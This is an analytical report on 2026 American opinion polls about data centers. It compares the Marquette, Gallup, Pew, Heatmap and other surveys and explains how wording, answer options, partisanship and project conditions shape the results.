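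Marquette could have tested the effect of the new wording by giving the old wording to a random half of the February sample, as it did with the company names in April. Without such a test, it is safest to start the Wisconsin series in February. The share choosing costs then rose from about 70% to 78% in six months. The October result shows only that a smaller majority already chose costs in the fall of 2025.

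### Was it the economy, or AI?

The rise in opposition to data centers might have been part of a broader worsening of the national mood between January and April, since people who feel gloomy about the country may give gloomier answers about most things. The United States began airstrikes on Iran on February 28. The share of adults who said gasoline prices had gone up a lot over the previous six months rose from 7% to 75%, and the share who called the national economy excellent or good fell from 35% to 25%.

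The Wisconsin surveys count against that explanation. Marquette finished its February interviews there nine days before the airstrikes. Half of the state's voters said gasoline prices had been falling, and 32% felt better off than a year earlier, compared with 30% who felt worse off. Yet 70% already said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. By the middle of March, the war had begun and only 26% felt better off, but the share who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits was almost unchanged at 69%. Nationally, most economic measures improved a little between May and July, but opposition to data centers did not drop. The economy could still have had some effect, but opinion on data centers does not seem to follow it closely.

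Opinion of AI is another possible explanation, since it was strongly related to opinion of data centers in April and just as strongly in July. In July, 87% of adults who said AI is bad for society said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits, while 59% of those who said AI is good said the benefits were greater.

But the two opinions did not move together over the following months:

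| | April | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Costs of data centers greater | 69% | 71% | 73% |

The share of respondents calling AI bad fell five points in May, slightly more than the margin of error for that change, while opposition to data centers did not fall. If people were simply applying their general opinion of AI to data centers, opposition should have dropped by about two points, which would be easy to miss. The comparison therefore can't show that AI is irrelevant, but it gives no sign that a worsening view of AI caused the rise in opposition after April. Marquette's trend on the AI question starts in April, so the same comparison can't be made for earlier months.

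### The gap between the parties

In October 2025, Wisconsin's Republicans and Democrats were only three points apart on Marquette's question. Franklin, the poll's director, called this interesting "because there is no difference by party", according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). He linked this to the issue being new and candidates not yet having campaigned on it.

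On this reading, voters had formed their opinions without guidance from politicians. If so, once candidates take positions on data centers, some voters should start to follow their own party's candidates, and the gap between the parties should grow.

As predicted, the gap in Wisconsin grew, and by August it was 30 points, with a margin of error of about nine. The increase since October is too large to be chance, although the change of wording makes its exact size uncertain. The timing fits the prediction less well, because the gap was already 30 points in February. Marquette found then that large majorities were undecided about the race for governor and that many voters did not know most of the candidates. Candidates are unlikely to have shown voters which side to take if those voters had not yet heard of them. National politicians, news coverage or local disputes may have influenced voters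 instead, but Marquette's questions don't distinguish between these.

The fall to 15 points in March may not be a real reversal, because a change in a gap combines the sampling errors of four groups of people. The margin of error for the change would be about 11 points with 850 voters in each survey, and about 15 with half-samples.

The national gap did not widen as the congressional campaigns got under way. It was 17 points in January and 14 in both April and July. It isn't clear why Wisconsin's parties are further apart than the country's. The state question is about projects in Wisconsin, and Democrats there may have reacted more strongly to them. Registered voters may also hold more partisan opinions than adults in general.

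The direction each party moved matters more for Franklin's argument than the size of the gap. The share of Wisconsin Republicans who chose costs rose from 55% in February to 64% in August, and the national surveys also show a clear rise among Republicans. The gap in Wisconsin arose because Democrats moved faster in the same direction and became nearly unanimous. If data centers had become an ordinary partisan dispute, Republicans would probably have grown more favorable as Democrats grew more hostile.

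Franklin's comments changed little as the figures moved. In February, 45% of Wisconsin Republicans thought the benefits were greater, compared with 24% of independents and 15% of Democrats. Wisconsin Radio Network's *New Marquette Law School Poll Regarding Data Centers* (2026) reported him saying that the 55% of Republicans with concerns were "hardly a ringing endorsement" for developers. In April, Wisconsin Public Radio quoted him describing "pretty much bipartisan skepticism" in the state and the country.

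These surveys can't fully test how campaigns affect opinion. Marquette's August interviews in Wisconsin began the day after the primary elections, before the two nominees for governor had spent much time campaigning against each other. In Marquette's last survey before the election (October 14 to 22), voters saw the Democrat, David Crowley, as doing more about data centers than the Republican, Tom Tiffany. *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026) reports similar results for education and healthcare costs.

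### A one-year ban

In August, Marquette also asked Wisconsin voters whether they favored or opposed "a ban on data center construction for at least a year". Two-thirds favored one.

| Wisconsin registered voters, August 2026 | Costs greater | Favor a ban of at least a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 67% |
| Republicans | 64% | 53% |
| Independents | 80% | 67% |
| Democrats | 94% | 83% |

Support for the ban was 11 points lower than agreement that the costs are greater, both overall and within each major party. So most people who object to data centers seem willing to halt construction, at least when a pollster proposes it. A minority apparently thinks the costs are greater but would still allow construction, perhaps on better terms.

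The drop was about the same size for Republicans and Democrats, but Democrats still favored a ban by 83% to 17%, while Republicans favored it by 53% to 46%. Marquette called Republicans "almost evenly split". Only about 205 Republicans answered, which gives a margin of error of about eight points, so we can't tell from the survey whether most Republicans in Wisconsin want a ban.

"Bipartisan" therefore accurately describes the judgment about costs, which majorities of both parties share. It describes support for a ban much less well, and it leaves out the 30-point gap between the parties on both questions.

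Among the other questions in the same survey, the closest match to data centers was a requirement that businesses offer paid family leave. The figures were almost identical, with 78% of voters in favor, including 64% of Republicans, 79% of independents and 93% of Democrats. The gap between the parties was somewhat smaller on greater accountability for police misconduct, which 72% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats favored. The parties took opposite sides on a special tax on millionaires, which 72% of Republicans opposed and 92% of Democrats favored. Opposition to data centers in Wisconsin is therefore common in both parties, but clearly more common among Democrats.

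In the ban question, "at least a year" could mean a short pause while officials write new rules or a permanent end to construction, so people who want either could say yes. Marquette did not specify whether the state or a local government would impose the ban. It also did not mention the three large projects already under construction, where a halt would have put people out of work. Support might be lower for a version that mentioned this.

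### How much the issue matters to voters

The Wisconsin surveys also measure how much data centers matter to voters, which the national ones do not. In August, Marquette gave Wisconsin voters ten issues and asked which mattered most to them. Data centers came seventh, with 5%, compared with 43% for inflation and the cost of living and 6% for property taxes. Another 7% chose data centers as their second most important issue, so about one voter in eight put them in the top two.

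This figure is low next to the 78% who said the costs are greater, and it led Martinez (2026), in *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election*, to doubt that the issue would affect the November vote. Still, fewer voters named abortion policy (4%), public schools (3%) or crime in their own community (1%) as the most important issue, and all three have featured in many campaigns.

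## What other polls asked and found

Few other pollsters in 2026 asked a cost-benefit question like Marquette's. Most asked about having a data center in the respondent's own area. The Pew Research Center asked about particular effects, such as those on jobs and energy costs. Critics outnumbered supporters in nearly all of these surveys, but the share of critics varied widely with the question and the answer choices.

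### A data center in one's own area

Gallup first asked about data centers between March 2 and 18, 2026, about three weeks before Marquette's April survey. Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 71% opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, and 27% favored it. Opponents felt more strongly than supporters, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favor.

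Gallup modeled its data center question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and the highest opposition Gallup has recorded on that question is 63%. Majorities in every party group opposed a local data center, with 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed.

Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, has asked voters four times, in the same words, whether they would support or oppose a data center near their home. In August 2025 about 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May and 75% in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). For the latest poll, the firm Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters online from August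 8 to 13, recruiting them by text message. More than 60% were strongly opposed. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans. Heatmap has since described the change over the year as more than 40 points, but opposition rose by 33 points.

Other pollsters who returned to the subject found the same direction:

- Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* puts local opposition among voters at 26% in March 2025, 52% in December and 65% in April 2026.
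- Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports a rise among adult citizens from 49% in a survey that ended in March 2026 to 61% in one conducted from June 16 to July 19.
- The POLITICO Poll asked about a site within three miles of people's homes. Opposition rose from 28% in January to 41% in July, while support fell from 37% to 24%, as the election site Electoral-vote.com noted in *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026).
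- Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* draws on a July survey of 1,100 likely voters.

In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that many Americans were skeptical, mainly because they expected harm to the environment and local resources. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* covered a Decision Desk poll by SurveyMonkey, which found 69% opposed, including 45% strongly opposed. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* covers one of the newest surveys, conducted from August 28 to 31.

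Supporters outnumbered opponents in a few surveys. In November 2025, before much of the rise in opposition, YouGov interviewed 1,000 people for a study designed by Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist. About 40% supported data centers in their area and 32% opposed them, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

In May 2026, RMG Research told 1,000 registered voters that data centers power the internet for remote work, telehealth, streaming and other everyday uses, and then found 49% in favor and 40% opposed, according to the Napolitan News Service. The description probably raised support, since it left out AI and electricity. A June poll by Milltown is harder to explain. It found 38% in support and 34% opposed, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), while most other pollsters were finding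 clear opposition.

### Effects on particular things

Pew surveyed 8,512 adults from January 20 to 26, 2026. It explained what data centers are and asked how much people had heard about them. It then asked the 6,715 who had heard at least a little whether data centers were mostly good, mostly bad or neither for five things, with "not sure" as another option. The question wording and these counts come from the survey's toplines, published in March (Pew Research Center, 2026).

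Pew repeated the survey with 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9 and published the results in September. Kennedy reported that the share of all adults who called data centers mostly bad rose on every item. The middle column of this table shows an estimate of how far the figures would have risen if greater awareness of data centers had been the only change.

| Mostly bad for | January | Expected in August from awareness alone | August |
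|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 47% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 46% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 36% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 15% | 21% |

Awareness matters because Pew's percentages are shares of all adults, and people who have never heard of data centers can't add to the "mostly bad" column. The share who had heard a lot grew from 25% to 35%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 25% to 12%. That leaves about 53% in August who had heard a little. In January, 63% of those who had heard a lot and 48% of those who had heard a little said data centers were bad for the environment. If each group had kept its January opinion, the August figure would have been:

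0.35 × 63% + 0.53 × 48% ≈ 47%

So growing awareness could explain about half of the 15-point rise on the environment and about two-thirds of the rise on energy costs. It could explain only about a third of the rise on quality of life, jobs and tax revenue, which suggests that people who already knew of data centers also came to think worse of them. These estimates assume that Pew again skipped people who had heard nothing about data centers, and that people who had newly heard of them thought like those who already knew a little.

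Views of data centers' effects on the local economy also worsened. In January, more people called them good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%). *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) found that by August the shares were about equal on both, at 21% to 24%. On the environment, energy costs and quality of life, only 4% saw a mostly good effect.

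Many people had no view on individual effects of data centers, especially on tax revenue, one of the main benefits that developers promise. In January, 17% of adults were unsure about the environment, 21% about energy costs and 27% about tax revenue, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*. Adding the 25% who had heard nothing about data centers brings the share without an opinion to 42% on the environment and 52% on tax revenue.

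The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about AI more broadly. They found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

### Reasons for support and opposition

In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Twenty-two percent raised quality-of-life concerns, such as traffic or a preference for other uses of the land, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*.

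About one in five opponents mentioned economic costs. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reported that higher utility bills alone accounted for 15%. Most of the remaining reasons concerned AI itself.

Supporters gave a narrower set of reasons. Two-thirds named economic benefits, including 55% who expected jobs and 13% who expected tax revenue. Few mentioned personal benefits from AI.

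A researcher who offers a list gets different results, because people tick things they would not have thought of themselves. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* describes a May survey in which 1,000 people could choose as many considerations as they liked:

| Would think about | Share |
|---|---|
| Higher energy or water prices | 59% |
| Harm to the environment | 50% |
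| Job losses from AI or automation | 44% |
| AI changing society for the worse | 37% |
| More local jobs | 27% |
| More local tax revenue | 27% |

Prices lead this list, although few of the opponents Gallup polled had mentioned them unprompted. Ansolabehere's survey suggests why both results can be right. It asked how a large facility would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life. About two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices, but expectations about quality of life were twice as important as price expectations in accounting for support. Because most people expected higher prices, that expectation did little to distinguish supporters from opponents.

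Gallup's March survey has a similar pattern. Opposition was 78% among people who worried about the environment and 52% among those who did not, a gap of 26 points. The gap was only eight points between people who worried about the supply and cost of energy (73%) and those who did not (65%).

The quality-of-life result needs some caution. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* points out that "quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, jobs or how comfortable a place feels. Anyone who already dislikes the idea of a data center nearby is likely to say it would make the area a worse place to live, so the answer may partly restate the opposition it is supposed to explain.

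The evidence suggests that people object to data centers in particular, not just to large buildings in general. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,007 adults from August 8 to 12 for *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development*, published by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. In the survey, 26% supported data centers and 46% opposed them. Supporters outnumbered opponents for every other kind of project, including housing (58% to 15%), roads (48% to 18%) and solar farms (47% to 22%).

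Seb Wride of Public First attributed the difference to growing concern about AI in general. The strong link Marquette found between the two opinions fits that explanation. But opponents in Gallup's survey mostly cited resources, and "water" and "power" were by far the most common words among both Republicans and Democrats in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*. People may dislike data centers because of AI but cite water and power when asked why.

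### Why the percentages differ

The table compares the surveys. "Neither" is the remainder after the two main answers. Depending on the survey, it includes people who were neutral, unsure or unfamiliar with data centers, or who skipped the question.

| Type of question | Survey | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Marquette | April | Adults | 69% | 30% | 1% |
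| Cost-benefit with middle answer | ARI | July | Registered voters | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Good or bad for the country | YouGov | August | General public | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Local-siting | Gallup | March | Adults | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| Local-siting | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Adult citizens | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Local-siting | Change Research | April | Voters | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% |
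| Local-siting | RMG Research | May | Registered voters | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Local-siting | Milltown | June | General public | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Local-siting | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | Adult citizens | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Local-siting | POLITICO | July | General public | 41% | 24% | 35% |
| Local-siting | ITIF | August | Adults | 46% | 26% | 28% |
| Local-siting | Heatmap | August | Registered voters | 75% | – | – |
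| Comfort with one nearby | Pew | July–August | Adults | 60% | – | – |
| Effect on the environment | Pew | July–August | Adults | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Effect on home energy costs | Pew | July–August | Adults | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Effect on quality of life nearby | Pew | July–August | Adults | 49% | 4% | 47% |

The most important difference between the polls is whether people could avoid taking a side. Gallup and Annenberg both asked about local construction in late winter, but Gallup found 71% opposed and Annenberg found 49%. About 2% of Gallup's respondents took no side, compared with 30% of Annenberg's. PhillyVoice reported the Annenberg support figures used in this comparison.

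An appealing middle answer can draw even more people away from the other options. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 42% said data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules, while 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits.

Answers also depend on whether a question is about the country or the respondent's own area. In YouGov's late-August survey, nearly two-thirds opposed construction in their own community, while 51% called it bad for the country and 20% called it good. Change Research found that 51% to 55% opposed building data centers nationally, 65% opposed building them in their local area, and even more opposed building them on property near their homes. Marquette's question was more about the country than the local area, but its result was close to the highest local figures, probably because it gave people only two answers.

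Whether a poll surveys all adults or only registered voters matters much less. About 77% of adults are registered, so even if opposition were 20 points lower among the rest, a poll of all adults would show opposition less than five points lower than a poll of registered voters. That difference is too small to explain why Heatmap found 75% opposed and Public First found 46% in the same week of August. Most of that gap must come from the answer options, the question wording and how the two firms recruited respondents.

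### How much people know

In December 2025, a majority of Americans had heard little or nothing about data centers, according to a survey by Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned firm. Aton (2025), in *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*, concluded that opinion on them was still malleable. Six months later, CBS News found that most people still felt they did not know a lot about them. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo for the advocacy group Climate Power, called voters' views "deeply fluid".

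Few people have firsthand experience either. In Milltown's poll, only 8% of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home.

Most people seem to know roughly what a data center is. When RMG Research asked voters to describe one, 47% of those who answered gave its core function, 28% its main uses and 14% its equipment. Only 4% were unsure. But the surveys did not test more detailed knowledge, such as how much water a data center uses or who pays for its power lines.

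Poll results seem to conflict on whether people who know more about data centers view them more favorably. CBS News found that unfamiliarity adds to people's unease, and that those who feel they know less are less likely to favor a data center in their area. But Pew found in January that people who had heard a lot about data centers were more negative than those who had heard a little. For example, 67% of those who had heard a lot said the effect on home energy costs was mostly bad, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little.

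These findings are compatible because the two surveys measured different things. A person who knows little about data centers may not want one nearby and may also be unsure whether it would raise bills. The CBS survey would count her as not supporting one, but Pew's would not count her as a critic. Hearing a lot about data centers is also different from knowing a lot about them. Much of what people heard in 2026 was about protests and rising bills, and those who already disliked data centers may have followed the news more closely.

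CBS News also found that people tended not to favor a local data center regardless of how much they felt they knew, so lack of knowledge can't be the only source of opposition. Aton was right that opinion could still change, but it became more negative between January and August, while the share of people who had heard of data centers rose from 75% to 88%.

### What the unsure answers imply for Marquette's 69%

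Some of Marquette's 69% must have come from people without a settled opinion. Two comparisons give a rough idea of how many.

The first uses the two local-siting surveys from late winter. Gallup found opposition 22 points higher and support 6 points higher than Annenberg did. If the two samples held the same views, most people who would have taken neither side leaned toward opposition when a pollster pressed them to choose.

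The second comparison uses questions about the country as a whole. In late August, YouGov found that 51% called data center construction bad for the country. In July, 73% of Marquette's respondents said the costs outweigh the benefits, again a difference of 22 points.

Subtracting 22 points from Marquette's April figure leaves about 47%. On this estimate, nearly half of adults would have given the critical answer even with the option of not choosing, and roughly another fifth only leaned that way. Supporters would have made up somewhat less than a quarter. Both comparisons involve different pollsters, wordings and samples, so the true figures could easily be several points higher or lower.

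Undecided people are unlikely to have reversed the April result. Costs led benefits by 39 points, so critics would still outnumber supporters among people with an opinion unless more than 39% of adults were undecided and chose costs. If undecided people simply guessed, about half would have chosen each answer, and the poll would have understated the lead among people with an opinion. If 40% of adults guessed, for instance, the other 60 out of every 100 would have been 49 critics, 10 supporters and one person who skipped the question.

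Marquette's January result is less secure. That month, 62% told Marquette the costs were greater, but the POLITICO Poll found 37% in support of a nearby data center, 28% opposed and 35% on neither side. Asking about a nearby site may explain part of the difference, but Marquette's majority may also have depended on undecided people who had to choose.

By the spring, most other surveys, like Marquette's, had found negative views of data centers. The pollsters had different sponsors and recruited respondents by different methods, from standing panels to text messages. The surveys were not all fully independent, since Public First conducted both the POLITICO and ITIF polls, but a flaw in one panel or one question could not have produced negative results in so many of them.

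The surveys are good evidence that Americans lean against data centers, but their agreement doesn't show that respondents are well informed. If people everywhere rely on the same headlines, they can all make the same mistake, and every poll will record it. The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how data centers affect bills or water supplies.

### Which groups differ

Democrats were more critical than Republicans in every survey that reported both parties, and several found a gap of about the same size:

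| Survey | Measure | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marquette, April | Costs greater | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| Gallup, March | Strongly oppose a local data center | 56% | 39% | 17 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Oppose a local data center | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Pew, July–August | Uncomfortable with one nearby | 68% | 54% | 14 |

Whether a poll finds that most Republicans oppose data centers depends on the answers it offers. In the POLITICO Poll, which left more room for neutral answers, only 33% of 2024 Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles, compared with 53% of Harris voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026).

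The surveys differ on whether the parties are moving apart. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, described attitudes as increasingly polarized over six months. But the gap between the parties did not widen in Marquette's national polling, and in Pew's surveys the share who saw harm to quality of life rose about as much among Republicans (from 24% to 42%) as among all adults (from 30% to 49%).

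Liberal Democrats are the most critical group in Pew's results, with 81% uncomfortable about a data center nearby. In January, 66% of them said data centers were bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats. Ideology made little difference among Republicans.

Age differences are less consistent. In Pew's January survey, 54% of adults under 30 saw harm to the environment from data centers, compared with 26% of those 65 and older. Annenberg found the most opposition among younger adults, but Gallup found no meaningful difference by age, and Marquette found only a slight one. Younger people may be more worried about the environment without being much more opposed to a data center near their home.

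Gallup found strong opposition among 55% of women and 43% of men. Greater exposure to news about data centers is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pew found that men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about them.

Rural residents don't stand out as especially opposed to data centers, although they have more at stake in future projects. Hatfield (2026) notes in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but most new ones are planned for rural areas. Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban and rural residents. In Pew's surveys, the share of rural residents who said data centers were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50%, still slightly below the national figure. Opposition in Gallup's survey varied somewhat more by region, at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in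 the West.

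## How wording, associations and conditions change the answers

Gallup and Annenberg used different samples, words and answer options, so comparing their polls can't show how much each difference affected the answers. A split-half experiment, like Marquette's with the names of Google and Meta, changes only one thing at a time.

Random variation also helps distinguish causes from correlations. Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*, reported that 53% of people living within a mile of a data center would support building one, compared with 31% of those 20 miles or more away. Living near one may have reassured people, but neighbors of data centers may also be more urban, or differ from everyone else in age, income or views of technology. A pollster could describe the same imaginary project to everyone and randomly vary how far away it would be. That would show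 how people react to reading about distance, but not how they would feel after living near a data center for years.

Many of the tests pollsters publish are weaker than this. Some ask the same people both versions of a question, so they can see what has changed and guess how the pollster expects them to react. Others ask people whether a fact makes them more or less supportive. Their answers may reflect their opinion of the fact more than any change in their support.

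### Linking data centers to Trump

Plautz and Marshall's figures come from the POLITICO Poll that Public First conducted online with 2,093 adults from January 16 to 19, 2026. One question was about a plan to build more data centers in the United States, and another was about a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country. The table shows the share in support of each.

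| | Plan to build more data centers | Trump's push to develop AI by building them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris voters | 49% | 28% | −21 |
| Undecided about the midterms | 36% | 15% | −21 |
| Women | 41% | 26% | −15 |
| Men | 58% | 46% | −12 |

The figures for men and women imply that overall support fell from about 50% to about 36%. The fall among Harris voters is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference would be about eight points even if only 300 of them had answered each question.

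Trump voters started at 61%. Plautz and Marshall give no figure for them on the second question, but they must have moved less than Harris voters. If they had stayed at 61%, the gap would have grown from 12 points to 33. So a pollster can make the partisan gap look small or large by choosing whether to mention the president. Marquette did not mention him, which may be one reason its national party gap is modest.

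The second question named Trump and gave AI as the purpose, and either change could have lowered support. Barry Rabe, an emeritus professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Plautz and Marshall that both labels have negative political associations. He thought Trump's name was especially damaging among Democrats and undecided voters, because their answers changed most. That is plausible, but the blogger Andy Masley points to a poll in which an "AI data center" was meaningfully less popular than a traditional one, so the AI label may also have contributed. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the question, mentioning Trump, AI, both or neither.

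Plautz and Marshall also don't say whether everyone answered both questions or each question went to a random half of the sample. If everyone answered both, some Harris voters may have noticed the contrast and used the second question to express their opinion of Trump.

The results are also nearly a year old. Half of adults backed a national build-out in January, but support has since fallen. The associations may now have smaller effects because fewer people favor a build-out to begin with.

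### Adding a middle answer

Morning Consult interviewed 2,202 registered voters from July 17 to 19, 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. They chose the statement closest to their view, and ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) gives the results:

- Data centers provide benefits, but they should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting local residents (42%).
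- The costs outweigh the benefits, and communities should limit construction (29%).
- Data centers provide important economic and technological benefits, and communities should support construction (14%).
- Not sure (15%).

Only days later, 73% of Marquette's national sample said the costs outweigh the benefits. The two results are compatible if most people in ARI's middle group would choose costs when they had only two answers. Suppose that everyone in the 29% would choose costs, everyone in the 14% would choose benefits, and a share c of the other 57% would choose costs:

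29 + 57c = 73, so c ≈ 0.77

About three-quarters of the people in the middle or unsure would then have to choose costs. Even if every unsure person did, matching Marquette's figure would still require more than two-thirds of the middle group (29 of 42 percentage points) to choose costs, just after agreeing that data centers provide benefits.

The two results are less contradictory than they sound. People who choose the middle statement in ARI's survey agree that there are benefits, but they don't have to weigh them against the costs. A person may think that a data center brings tax revenue but that residents currently get a bad deal, which better rules would fix. That person would choose the middle answer in ARI's survey and "costs" in Marquette's.

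The calculation treats the two samples as if they came from the same population, although Marquette interviewed adults and Morning Consult interviewed registered voters. The wording also differed. Each of ARI's statements combines a judgment with a policy, so someone who thinks the costs are greater but doesn't want communities to limit construction had no suitable answer. To measure the effect of the middle option properly, a pollster would have to remove it for a random half of one sample, which neither did.

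ARI wants rules for AI, and the middle answer describes rules that few people would oppose. In the same survey, 74% supported making large data centers disclose their electricity use, and 78% supported making companies pay for grid upgrades. ARI's headline adds the first two groups to report that 71% want "stronger rules or limits on construction". A developer could add the first and third groups and report that 56% of voters recognize the benefits of data centers. Both sums are correct, but neither measures how many people would vote for a particular project.

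### A ban, and what it competes with

Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In August, 67% of Wisconsin voters told Marquette they favored a ban of at least a year, when the only alternative was to oppose one. In a national Napolitan News Service poll in May, 41% of voters chose a candidate who would ban new data centers because of energy and water use, and 42% chose one who would build them for jobs and tax revenue. In ARI's July survey, 23% preferred a moratorium on all new data centers, while 57% preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and bills.

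These are different groups of voters, and the bans differ in length, so only part of the drop from 67% to 23% is due to the alternatives. The pattern still makes sense because many people would accept either a pause or strict rules and will agree to whichever one a pollster mentions. When Public First asked about a list of policies in August, respondents strongly supported a temporary pause. According to Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), they also overwhelmingly supported making data centers pay their full electricity costs. Support for a pause in that poll doesn't show that someone would still want one if data centers had to pay those costs.

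### Conditions on a project

Pollsters have also tested arguments about how data centers should be built. Global Strategy Group interviewed 1,000 registered voters from an opt-in online panel for Navigator's survey of December 4 to 8, 2025. When asked about a data center in their own community, 36% supported it, 32% opposed it and 32% were unsure.

The survey also presented an argument that building more data centers would bring economic growth, good local jobs and an advantage over China. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) compared two replies to it. One was that the country should protect consumers and the environment as it builds, and make technology companies pay their fair share. People preferred this reply to the original argument by 44 points. The other was that the country should "slow or stop the rampant construction of data centers", which people preferred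 to the original argument by only 4 points.

The replies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the 40-point difference. The stronger reply accepts construction and asks for little that anyone would oppose. The weaker reply contains several claims a voter might doubt, including harm to health and a complaint about making "tech billionaires even richer". The test also took place before most of the rise in opposition, so a proposal to slow construction might do much better today.

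Three surveys from the summer of 2026 come closer to asking what would make a project acceptable. The first is the ARI poll. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports the second, an online survey of 1,007 likely voters that the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, conducted on June 10 and 11. Cygnal's *Abbott Data Center Plan Memo* (2026) reports the third, a survey of 800 likely voters in Texas, and advises candidates on how to campaign on Governor Greg Abbott's plan.

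| Survey | Terms of the project | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | No AI-specific rules | 21% | 57% |
| AI Policy Institute | AI safety guardrails | 47% | 38% |
| ARI | Discloses electricity use, pays for its own grid infrastructure, goes through public review | 58% | 24% |
| Cygnal (Texas) | Commitments alone | 46% | 45% |
| Cygnal (Texas) | Commitments plus jobs, school revenue and bill relief | 55% | 34% |

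Guardrails raised acceptance by 26 points, to 47%, in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the largest increase in the table. The institute calls this majority support, but it is a plurality. The comparison might exaggerate the effect, since telling people that a data center has no AI rules could alarm them. But 57% would keep out such a data center, which is no higher than the opposition in other polls that summer, and those polls didn't mention rules. So some people who would ordinarily oppose a data center seem to accept one with guardrails.

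In Texas, the package of local benefits raised support by nine points and reduced opposition by 11. Cygnal tested jobs, school revenue and bill relief together, so one of the three might account for most of the change. The resulting 55% support differs from an even split by more than the margin of error, but it applies only to Texas, whose voters may be more favorable than average.

ARI's 58% is the highest figure, but its question was easier to say yes to. Morning Consult asked whether people would *allow* a project that met the requirements, and people can allow a building they don't want. ARI also has no matching figure for a project without them, so the survey can't show how much support the requirements added.

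A majority will therefore tell a pollster they would accept a data center on some terms. But the two packages that reached a majority combined several conditions, and both came from organizations that promote such terms. No survey here shows that a single promise, such as jobs or careful use of water, would be enough.

The source of the power also seems to matter. Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026) reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by 16 points when the question was about data centers powered by fossil fuels, while supporters outnumbered opponents by 25 points when it was about clean energy. If the share of undecided people was the same each time, about 20% of respondents supported data centers powered by clean energy but opposed those powered by fossil fuels. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and it compared the best case with the worst without including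 a version that left out the power source. For comparison, Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports that in a later survey, voters' support fell only from 43% for building data centers nationally to 35% for building them in their own community.

Higher bills reduce support. In the POLITICO Poll, a $10 rise in monthly energy bills halved support for a local data center. At $25, only 39% of those who had been open to one still supported it, and at $50 almost 60% were opposed. Christopher Borick, a political scientist at Muhlenberg College, told Plautz and Marshall that such a quick fall suggests weak support. A 2023 University of Chicago poll on fighting climate change found a similar drop. A majority were willing to pay $1 a month, but only 43% were willing to pay $10.

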